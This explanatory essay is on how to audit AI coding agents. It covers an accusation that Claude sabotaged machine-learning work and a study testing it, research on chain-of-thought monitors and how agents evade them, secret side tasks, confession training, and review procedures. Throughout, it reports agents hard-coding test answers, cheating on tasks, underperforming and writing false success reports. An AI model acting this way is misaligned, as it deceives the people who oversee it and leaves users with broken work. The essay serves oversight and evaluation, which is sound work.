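In late November 2026, some developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning work. One of them, Pietro Schirano, warned that Claude would undermine such projects from start to finish. A post by a user called Astropulse appeared to confirm the accusation and drew 1.2 million views. According to 机器之心's *Claude被指蓄意破坏AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astropulse found several faults in code that Claude wrote to train an image model. At every step, the code recomputed data that it should have stored, and it froze a component against explicit instructions.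 Claude's documentation also described a different training scheme from the one in the code.

Anyone with the code can check faults like these, but a careless agent could make all of them. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work, though it admitted having hidden limits on one model's research abilities in June. An employee also said that training had restricted some of the research skills of a later model, Fable 5.2. So users had some reason to be suspicious, and asking Claude about its motives would only have produced another stated reason.

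Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) is a counterfactual test of the accusation. Du kept the model and the tasks the same and varied what the agent heard about how people would use its code. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes the later version of the study, which covered 855 sessions and four conditions:

- the plain task
- a statement that the code would become training data for a new model
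- the same statement, with the addition that no human would review the code
- the training-data statement, with the addition that a senior engineer would review every line

In the main task, Claude had to rewrite part of a neural network to run faster on a graphics chip. A session counted as a success only if the new code compiled, gave the same results as the original on fresh random inputs, and ran faster. This combines differential testing on hidden inputs with a speed test, and the agent's own report did not affect the score.

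The first results seemed to support the accusers, since the success rate fell from 0.92 in the plain condition to 0.69 when Claude was told that its code would train a new model and that nobody would review it. らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese summary that quotes the study, reports that the gap shrank to 7% when Du repeated the experiment on 36 new network designs, with a 95% interval from a 25% drop to an 11% gain. The first run had stopped sessions after 20 minutes, which affected some conditions more than others. With 60 minutes, about nine in ten sessions succeeded in every condition, although the sessions without review ran 25% longer than the plain ones and took 22% more turns.

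In the second task, Claude had to repair a planted bug in a script that trains a small language model. Du ran each repaired script and checked that the trained model's error fell in the normal range. All 162 sessions passed. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate on this bug is probably below 2%. However, a task that the agent always completes can't show a small difference between conditions.

If Claude sabotaged work when it expected the work to train new models and thought no one was watching, its code should have been worse in that condition. With enough time, it wasn't noticeably worse. This is good evidence against that kind of sabotage on tasks like these, and it doesn't depend on knowing what Claude was thinking. The extra turns remain unexplained. Du suggests that the agent may have spent them checking its work, but someone determined to see sabotage could count the delay as sabotage.

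The study does not settle the broader accusation that a model does poor machine-learning work whatever it is told about the purpose. Such a model would score about the same in all four conditions, as would one whose training had limited its skills. The tasks were also short and had clear right answers, unlike the long projects behind the complaints. A follow-up could give the agent the same numerical code twice, once as part of a language model and once as part of a weather forecast, and compare how well it handles each.

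### Faults that tests seldom reach

Suppose a parser is wrong on one of the 1,416 strings that the random test draws from. A run of 300 draws would miss the error about 81% of the time. Someone who planted the fault could choose a string that the test never draws.

Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, planted faults in programs that agents revised and shared, letting one kind of request skip a confirmation step. The altered programs passed the routine evaluation, and only a separate test aimed at that kind of request exposed the fault. Running more random tests helps when failures are scattered among ordinary inputs, but finding a narrow trigger usually requires reading the diff and asking what each new condition is for.

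Tests of the finished program also miss much of what an agent did to produce it. An agent could write a perfect parse_duration and delete a colleague's notes while doing so. In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) turned users' complaints about coding agents into 647 tasks and recorded agents' commands and file changes as they attempted them. Some users had complained that an agent asked to modify a specific file had created or deleted others. Across five combinations of agent and model, the researchers confirmed 642 anomalies. They designed the tasks to provoke failures and used mostly small models, so the count is a poor guide to how often anomalies occur in ordinary work. But someone who only ran the resulting code would miss many side effects such as unrequested file changes.

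### Right results from wrong reasoning

Code can also give right answers for reasons that don't hold under other conditions. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In four of the 20 attempts with the main model, and four of the eight with two other models, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right but failed when conditions changed.

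In another part of the study, the researchers gave agents background information that was partly false. All five used the evidence to reject the false part, but one then justified its choice of measurement with physics that contradicted its own data.

The samples are very small, and open-ended science differs from fixing a function. The paper concludes that evaluators should score the result, the mechanism and the agent's honesty separately. Its proposed test is still largely behavioural, though. An evaluator puts the agent in a setting where the standard measurement is known to fail and checks whether the agent notices. An auditor can similarly test code by changing a condition that should be irrelevant according to the agent's explanation. If the result changes, the explanation was wrong, even if the code worked well before.

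### The same code from different aims

Two agents could return identical, general versions of parse_duration for different reasons. One might be trying to give the user a working parser, while the other is trying to pass and writes the general version because it expects hidden tests. Testing the function can't tell the agents apart, because their code is the same. On the next task, if the second agent sees no sign of hidden tests, it may go back to special cases.

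The special-case branch is ambiguous too. An agent that wanted only to pass the visible test would write it, but so would one that mistakenly thought the request was about a single string. Telling the second agent what the user meant would probably fix the problem, but the first might just find a less obvious shortcut.

An auditor can separate these aims only by testing the agent on tasks where they lead to different code. For example, the auditor could run the parse_duration task several times with a clear statement that every compound string must work, then several more times with both that statement and a mention of hidden tests. Misunderstanding is a good explanation if the special cases disappear once the request is clear, but a poor one if they disappear only when the agent also hears about the tests.

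Yu and Cui found it hard to trace unsafe code to its source, because separate agents sometimes produced the same unsafe behaviour independently. A simple method that searched for code reproducing the behaviour, and chose the match with the most similar text, identified the origin in 26.6% of cases. A method that also compared how programs handled other inputs, and traced matches back through earlier versions, identified it in 96.8%. An agent's aims are harder to trace than its code, because no archive holds earlier versions of them and the auditor has to think of a possible aim before designing a task to test for it. The agent's written reasoning can sometimes suggest an aim to test.

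## What the agent's written reasoning adds

Suppose the two agents that returned identical versions of parse_duration had recorded their reasoning. One wrote, "The user wants any mix of hours, minutes and seconds to work." The other wrote, "There are probably hidden tests with other strings, so a special case won't pass." Only the reasoning would give an auditor grounds to worry about how the second agent will handle a task with no hidden tests.

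The strongest argument for the rival view is that an agent's reasoning can reveal an aim straight away, even if that aim may not affect its code until a later task. Models are also often surprisingly open about behaving badly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that models exploiting flaws in their training tasks often write things like "Let's hack". They accept that the text is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, but argue that it can still expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that developers should try to preserve this ability to monitor models.

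### Why hard tasks leave more in the text

Part of the argument for reading an agent's written reasoning comes from how most language models are built. To produce each word or piece of a word, the model passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes something, because the written text becomes new input at the bottom of the stack. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing, so the model has to write down some of the steps when a task needs a longer chain.

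In principle, a model could use words in a sense that no reader would understand. So far, models have mostly used words as people do, probably because they learned from human writing. Models also write out their reasoning on easier tasks, where they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues are less confident in this habit, since training could change it.

METR tested the argument by replacing the easy hints of earlier experiments with clues that often took work to decode. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten unaided attempts. The answers were whole numbers that it was unlikely to guess, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. To decode one clue, the model had to count the characters in a line of placeholder text and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without written reasoning, METR found only three in which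 a model plausibly neither showed its decoding nor mentioned the clue.

METR also gave a detector model the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector recognized 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It did about as well when the clue was easy enough for the model being tested to decode without writing anything.

These results are impressive, but METR judged the 21,272 runs by a lenient standard. A run passed if the reasoning showed the main steps, even if the model lied about where they came from. In METR's example, a model could say that a dream had told it to multiply 8 by 2 and still pass. The researchers also used an odd prompt to make models rely on the clues, and the runs without clues used easier questions, so the detector may have picked up on differences unrelated to the clues.

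The argument also applies least to the faults that reviewers of coding agents see most often. Planting a security hole across several files without breaking anything probably takes planning. But an agent can add a branch that returns 5,400 for "1h30m" after reading the test once, and it can write "All tests pass" with no planning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that on a hard task the model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. The title of a later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), makes a similar point.

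### Monitors with and without the reasoning

The value of reasoning text is easier to measure by having a judge model, called a monitor, look for misbehaviour in the same sessions with and without that text. An OpenAI study from early 2025 used a monitor to look for cheating by coding agents. According to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the monitor caught substantially more cheating when it could read the reasoning, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

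In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Some plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning. The tests closest to an audit give the agent programming tasks with limits on code length or running time that are meant to be impossible to meet, so an agent that passes has presumably cheated. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

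The researchers score a monitor by the geometric mean of two rates:

score = √(share of misbehaviour caught × share of innocent runs left alone)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The score still depends on correct labels, which are hard to guarantee for the "impossible" tasks. For example, an agent might honestly meet a very tight length limit with a terse program, and a monitor would be right not to flag it.

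Two 2026 studies measured how often a monitor catches misbehaving agents when it wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks and 2,352 legitimate runs. As the monitor, GPT-5.4 scored the cheating runs in three versions: complete, with the reasoning rewritten to remove explicit mentions of cheating, and with all the agent's commentary removed. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested agents that had a secret second task to complete without the monitor noticing.

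| Runs | What the monitor could read | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, cheating agents | Actions and full reasoning | 82% |
| Bercovich and colleagues, cheating agents | Actions and reasoning without explicit mentions of cheating | 62% |
| Bercovich and colleagues, cheating agents | Actions only | 44% |
| METR, GPT-5 with a secret second task | Outputs and reasoning | 80% |
| METR, GPT-5 with a secret second task | Outputs only | 52% |

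Without the commentary, the share of cheating the monitor caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell by almost half. Bercovich and colleagues also report the chance that the monitor would rate a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The first measure is more useful to an auditor, who can follow up only a limited number of false alarms.

The study's design probably exaggerates how much the agents' written reasoning helps. The agents were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task, so they had reason to discuss cheating openly. Legitimate runs also have the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons, which suggests that the researchers removed commentary only from the cheating runs. A fairer test would remove it from both groups.

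METR's setup was also artificial, with only six main tasks and nine secret ones, but its results still show how little evidence a record of actions can contain. When GPT-5 was the monitor, it tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the secret task in its reasoning. The only visible sign in those runs might be a number or a few words in a notes file, which even a careful human reader of the log could miss.

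Seeing the agent's reasoning made less difference to monitors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out revealing parts. Monitors also caught Claude very often without the summaries, so there was less room for improvement.

The written reasoning of more recent models may reveal less to a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline relative to GPT-5.6 Sol held at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that told the model to evade them. Overall, Astra was less likely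 than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Useful text that isn't faithful

A chain of thought can help a monitor without being faithful. If an agent's reasoning mentions a leaked answer key, a monitor can flag the mention even if the agent gives a false account of how it used the key. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured faithfulness and monitorability separately in models trained to reason more briefly. The shorter reasoning was mostly less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions, which was the paper's measure of faithfulness. But the models acknowledged planted influences about as often as before.

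The opposite can happen too. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a study of reasoning about security vulnerabilities that found causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, yet a panel of judge models failed as a monitor even when given the correct answer. A low faithfulness score is therefore a poor reason to stop reading an agent's reasoning, and a high score doesn't mean a reader will spot the problem.

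### Reasoning text compared with final answers

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, estimated how much people miss if they read only a model's final answer. The study used the same hint experiment as the keyword comparison described earlier. Young searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words from the hint in each of 10,506 cases where one of twelve open-weight models had followed a misleading hint.

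| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint words in the reasoning | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No hint words in the reasoning | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss about 67% of these cases. Reading the reasoning as well would reduce that to 11.8%, the cases where neither mentioned the hint. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that the reasoning didn't, so someone who has read the full reasoning learns little more about the hint from the answer.

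The omissions are weak evidence of deception because many of the answers were too short to include any reasoning. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the models that omitted hints most usually answered with a single letter. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning reached A as the right answer to an anatomy question and noted that the supplied key said C, but its reply was only "C". Keyword searches can overcount mentions, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons.

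A few cases were more like a misleading work report. In one, DeepSeek's R1 answered a question about diabetes and urinary catheters that included a hint to a wrong answer. In its reasoning, it noted that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. But in its answer, it argued for the hinted option by saying that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, an explanation that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A coding agent could similarly copy a value from a test, then blame a greedy regular expression in its report. An auditor who could read the reasoning might find the real source of the value in seconds.

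*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing each word. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers did much worse than monitors that could read its reasoning, even though these models can take more steps without writing, which could make their reasoning less revealing. In several examples from one small model, more passes led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned a planted cue, although the reasoning still did. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't present them as typical.

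### Training models to confess

If final messages leave out so much, a developer might train the model to write a separate, honest one. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5 in late 2025, according to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" saying whether it followed its instructions. A separate judge model checks the confession for accuracy, and training rewards an accurate confession even if it admits to breaking the rules.

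The reward for the main answer doesn't depend on the confession. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

This changes the incentive described earlier, where an agent that admitted skipping work lost the points for finishing it. Suppose the agent earns *h* points if the judge accepts its report as honest and none otherwise. If the judge catches a false denial with probability *c*, denying a violation earns (1 − *c*)*h* on average. If the judge wrongly rejects a true confession with probability *e*, confessing earns (1 − *e*)*h* on average. Confessing therefore earns more whenever *c* is greater than *e*. This holds even if the judge catches 10% of false denials, provided it rejects fewer than 10% of true confessions.

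OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as questions that invite made-up facts and problems that it could solve only by cheating. The model confessed much more often than it had before the training. OpenAI reported that the average rate of false negatives, where the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, was 4.4%. If that is a share of all runs rather than of violations, a model that broke instructions in 20% of runs would fail to confess 22% of its violations.

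The reward also depends on which violations the judge model can recognize. If an agent mistakenly treats "1h30m" as the only input parse_duration was meant to handle, it will report no violations. A judge that makes the same mistake will reward that report, but a hidden test on "2h15m" would still expose the fault. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and that the experiments were fairly small.

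Other researchers have tried to separate the honest reporter from the model that does the work. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), a second persona exists only in a small set of added weights, which the researchers switch off while the main model is working, so training the persona to be honest can't affect the main model's behaviour. The paper also cites a method that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Afterwards, the models were more likely to admit hidden aims too.

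A confession seems most useful for deciding which sessions a person should check. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* suggests sending any output to human review if its confession reports a violation or serious uncertainty. A missing confession shouldn't exempt a session from the usual tests.

### What an admission shows and what silence shows

If an agent's reasoning includes "I'll return the expected value so the test passes", the auditor can look in the diff for a branch that does this and test the code with a different input. This takes a minute and doesn't require trusting the agent. The agent may not have taken the shortcut, since agents often consider one and then decide against it. The statement is a reason to investigate, but the auditor should base the verdict on what the investigation finds.

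Silence is harder to use. Suppose that 100 sessions in every 1,000 involve cheating, and that a monitor catches 82% of them while flagging 5% of honest sessions, as in the best case from Bercovich and colleagues. It would flag 82 cheating sessions and 45 honest ones, so about 65% of its flags would be right. It would pass 873 sessions, and 18 of those (2%) would involve cheating. In general, if a share *p* of sessions involve cheating, the monitor catches a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of honest sessions, the share of cheating among the sessions it passes is

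*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Here, a clean result lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to 2%. How much it lowers the chance depends on *d*, which an auditor rarely knows for the agent and the kind of fault in question. If the agent didn't mention cheating, as in the rewritten runs, *d* would be 62% and the chance would fall to about 4%. If the monitor caught only one cheat in ten, the chance would fall only to 9.5%.

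The catch rate can fall without the auditor noticing. If a product shows only a summary of the reasoning, a reader can't tell whether the agent or the summarizer left something out. Training that targets the reasoning text can also make it less informative, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

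Jarmak makes the same recommendation. Suspicious reasoning can be grounds for reviewing a session even if the code looks fine and the attempted shortcut failed, but a suspicious action still needs explaining when the reasoning looks innocent.

The hardest case for an auditor is the second parse_duration agent, whose code and log are in order but whose reasoning mentions hidden tests. The auditor can accept the function, because rejecting correct code would gain the user nothing and the agent may have mentioned the tests without being guided by them. The rival view would count the mention against the agent, but the auditor can follow it up with the reruns described earlier, with and without a mention of hidden tests. If special cases appear only when the tests aren't mentioned, the reasoning will have led the auditor to a real problem that no check of the original function could have found.

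## Building the checks into code review

No reviewer has time to apply every check described so far to every change. Review has to be quick or people will skip it, and reviewers now often save time by relying on text the agent wrote. They can fix much of this problem by deciding what counts as success before the agent starts and looking at the code before reading the agent's report.

### How developers review agents' work now

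*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards and relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a good guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had read every line and that the lines "looked legit".

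The first two shortcuts are unsafe because agents often abandon parts of their plans and incorrect patches often pass tests. The last is probably the riskiest, because it leads people to trust the agent most where they are least able to notice a mistake.

The developers didn't use these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several complained that they had to review the code again after each fix because the agent might have changed something else. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large company as the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who delegate longer jobs may work differently.

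Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 61% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% who would block a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to count their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence (55.2% against 28.5%) and less likely to count test coverage.

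These answers are self-reports too, and people may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no detectable difference. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had no visible review by a person. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed the agents' about as often as the people's (about 30% and 31%). About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the people's. GitHub also doesn't record whether developers check the code on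 their own machines before opening a pull request.

Reviewing AI-generated code may take slightly longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### A clearer display can raise confidence more than accuracy

One remedy for logs that are too long to read is to display them better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies of 12 people each, with an agent that uses a web browser instead of writing code. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

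For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements of each task, marked which ones the agent had met, and linked each mark to the relevant step. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half the time with this display and half the time with a plainer one. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the plainer one, a difference of only two correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the plainer one.

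The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it marked requirements according to the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. In their second study, participants who accepted wrong answers had often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

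In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) reports a much better result. Ten developers identified the cause of a coding agent's failure 42% of the time from the raw log, and 89% of the time from a structured explanation with a diagram and suggested fixes. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7. The study had one author and 20 participants, half of them non-technical, and used short programming exercises. Participants also knew that the agent had failed and only had to say why. Reviewers usually have to find out whether anything is wrong, so a display that helps with diagnosis could still do little for review.

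Code review displays would be more useful if they separated the agent's claims from results produced by other software. A green tick could then mean that a test had passed on the reviewer's own server.

### Deciding what counts as success

The procedure begins before the agent does. Whoever asks for the change writes down what the finished code must do, what must stay the same, and what the agent may touch. For parse_duration, the list might be:

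- "1h30m" gives 5,400 seconds, "2h15m" gives 8,100 and "1h30m20s" gives 5,420.
- Strings with one unit, such as "45m", give the same results as before.
- "soon" still raises an error.
- Only the parser and its tests change.

The reviewer should keep some of the examples, such as "2h15m", somewhere the agent can't read.

A list of requirements written after the agent finishes is easy to fit to whatever it delivered. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often shifted as they watched the agent work, and one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. Such shifts are sometimes reasonable, because people learn what they want from seeing a first attempt. If the list is written beforehand, a reviewer who relaxes a requirement at least has to do it openly.

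Tests seldom cover everything that matters, and a person reading the diff can see at once that `if text == "1h30m"` is suspicious. Reviewers would lose that check under a proposal from one developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who argued that nobody would need to look at the source code if people took full responsibility for the tests.

### Reading the code before the report

When the agent finishes, the reviewer rereads the original request, looks at the list of changed files, reads the diff and runs the code. They write down a provisional verdict before opening the agent's report.

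The reason for this order is that a plausible account can shape how people read the evidence. Someone who has just read that compound durations now parse correctly may skim the code for confirmation. None of these studies tested the order directly, so the benefit is an inference from the way reasonable-looking processes misled participants. The order is harder to follow when a change touches 40 files, because a reviewer may need a guide to find things. A compromise is to have a tool extract the file and function names from the report and leave out its statements about success.

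Asking the agent to check its own work does not replace this step. Qiao and colleagues sorted ten developers into four groups by how well they did and how well they could explain the result. The groups that most often asked the agent to verify something spent the least time testing for themselves. The sample is tiny, but the habit is easy to understand, because developers can feel they have checked the work when they have only asked the agent to do so. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that did the work may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that people use to justify accepting the work.

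### Running the tests again

A test result from the agent's session may depend on a file that it never committed or a package that it installed by hand. The reviewer should therefore run the tests in a fresh environment. For a Python project, the commands might look like this, with 4f2a91c standing for the commit under review:

```shell
git worktree add --detach ../audit 4f2a91c
cd ../audit
python -m venv fresh
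. fresh/bin/activate
pip install -r requirements.txt
pytest
```

The first command makes a separate copy of the project at that commit. The next ones create an empty Python environment and install the packages that the project lists, and the last one runs the tests. Many teams have a build server that does something similar for every pull request. A server or an isolated container is safer than a developer's laptop because nobody has approved the code yet. The code should have no access to live passwords or customer data.

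The choice of commit matters because evidence about one version is often attached to another. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and told the developer it was "already on that PR". The pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the main branch didn't contain it. If the main branch has changed since the agent started, the reviewer should test the code that the merge would produce.

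The agent may also have edited the tests. If the diff changes a test file, the reviewer should run both the old and new versions and find out why any results differ.

### Taking the report apart

After reaching a provisional verdict, the reviewer splits the report into separate claims. Most claims concern an action, an outcome, the scope of a result or a cause, and each kind needs different evidence. The examples in the table are all from Yang and colleagues.

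| Claim about | Evidence to look for | A claim that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The log and the diff | The agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places. In one of them, it had imported the code for the tooltip but never displayed it. |
| An outcome | The full output of a check, or a fresh run | The agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line beginning "Checked 236 files". A later run found a formatting error. |
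| Scope | Other inputs, other parts of the program, the right version | The agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and promised that the user would see everything. The interface still asked for 100. |
| A cause | A test with the supposed cause changed | The agent said that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs. The user had a trial run in which it did. |

The reviewer marks each claim as supported, refuted or unverified. Unverified means nobody has found good evidence either way, which is normal for many claims and no reason to accuse the agent of anything. If the decision to merge depends on an unverified claim, somebody has to find the evidence first. Other claims can stay unverified.

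Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review tools could automate part of this by linking each claimed outcome to the logged action that verified it and flagging any outcome without one. In a case they describe, the agent claimed "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files, and a flag would have caught that claim.

Corrections should keep whatever was true in the report. In the tooltip case, a good correction removes one place from the report and keeps the others. Yang and colleagues point out that if evaluators reward agents only for avoiding false claims, agents may learn to report less. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overly cautious, to see whether it gives the accurate one the highest score.

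The reviewer should also correct the pull request description before merging. Other developers and agents may later use it as a record of what the project does, and they are unlikely to repeat the checks.

### The audit of parse_duration

In its report on parse_duration, the agent wrote, "Compound durations now parse correctly. All tests pass. The cause was a greedy regular expression." The third sentence can be read as a claim about the old bug or about the agent's reason for its change, so the reviewer has four claims to check.

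| Claim | What the reviewer does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Runs the project's one test on a fresh copy of the commit | Supported |
| Compound durations now parse correctly | Calls the function with "2h15m" and gets 7,200 instead of 8,100 | Refuted |
| A greedy regular expression caused the old bug | Makes the pattern non-greedy in the old code and still gets 3,600 for "1h30m" | Refuted |
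| That diagnosis is why the agent added the branch | Needs reruns of the agent | Unverified |

The first verdict doesn't show that the agent itself ran the test, so the reviewer would look for the run in the log. If the agent hadn't run it, its claim was right by luck, and its next report would deserve a closer check.

The third check takes one extra character. Changing `\d+` to `\d+?` tells Python to match as few digits as possible instead of as many:

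```python
match = re.match(r"(\d+?)([hms])", text)
```

The result is the same because the pattern still has to match every digit before the first unit letter. The old function failed because it used a single match and ignored the rest of the string, not because of greedy matching.

A false diagnosis could still have been the agent's real reason. A model could write a bad fix because its earlier reasoning contained a bad diagnosis, just as people often act on mistaken beliefs. Refuting the third claim therefore doesn't refute the fourth, although a branch for one exact string would be an odd way to fix a greedy pattern.

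The reviewer can reject the change without settling this. The most useful reply gives the agent the failing input, "2h15m", and the expected result. When a new version comes back, the reviewer reruns every example on the original list and reads what changed since the version they last saw. This makes the repeated reviews that developers complained about less of a burden. The reviewer should also add a new hidden example, because the agent has now seen "2h15m".

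### Testing whether the visible test prompted the branch

If the team plans to give the agent many similar tasks, the reviewer can also test whether the visible test prompted the agent to write the branch. The reviewer runs the agent several times on the original project and several times on a copy without that test, keeping the model version, request and tools the same. The test also has to be removed from the copy's saved history, since an agent can search old commits.

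Suppose the agent writes a special case in 8 of 10 runs with the test and 1 of 10 without it. If the test made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 0.3% of the time:

(C(10,8) × C(10,1) + C(10,9) × C(10,0)) / C(20,9) = 460 / 167,960 ≈ 0.003

Here C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and the calculation assumes that the 9 special cases fell at random among the 20 runs. With three runs in each group, the lowest possible chance would be 1 in 20, which occurs when all three runs with the test have the branch and none of the others do.

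The user's request also mentioned "1h30m", so if the branch persists without the test, the agent may have copied the string from the request. To find out, the reviewer could try a third version in which the request describes compound durations without giving an example. Removing the test also takes away one of the agent's ways of checking its work, which might itself change the agent's behaviour. Replacing the test with one that covers several strings would avoid this, though it changes the task in another way.

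A good record of the session can suggest which cause to test. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores, for each piece of code an agent changes, the test failure that came just before the change. The system takes the failure text from the test run, so it doesn't depend on the model's account. For parse_duration, it could show that the agent added the branch right after test_compound_duration failed with 3,600 instead of 5,400. This would show only the order of events, and the agent might have written the branch anyway, but it would suggest the test, rather than the regular expression, as the cause to check.

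The system also saves the model's explanation of each repair in a separate table. Storage use was low, typically 52 to 68 kilobytes per task, but the evaluation covered only 30 small programming exercises. Much larger projects would presumably need more.

### Letting another model check the claims

Splitting reports by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the session record, and quote the evidence for its verdict. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found in real sessions. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

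They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The main score, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding bad claims and one for recognizing good ones. The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| False or unsupported claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False or unsupported claims missed | 63 | 195 |
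| Good claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

In this sample, about one claim in five was false or unsupported. FaithDetector missed 13% of these bad claims, while the simple question missed 40%. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, 3.3% were false or unsupported. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector flagged this claim, but the simple question didn't.

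Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The file had been absent beforehand and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

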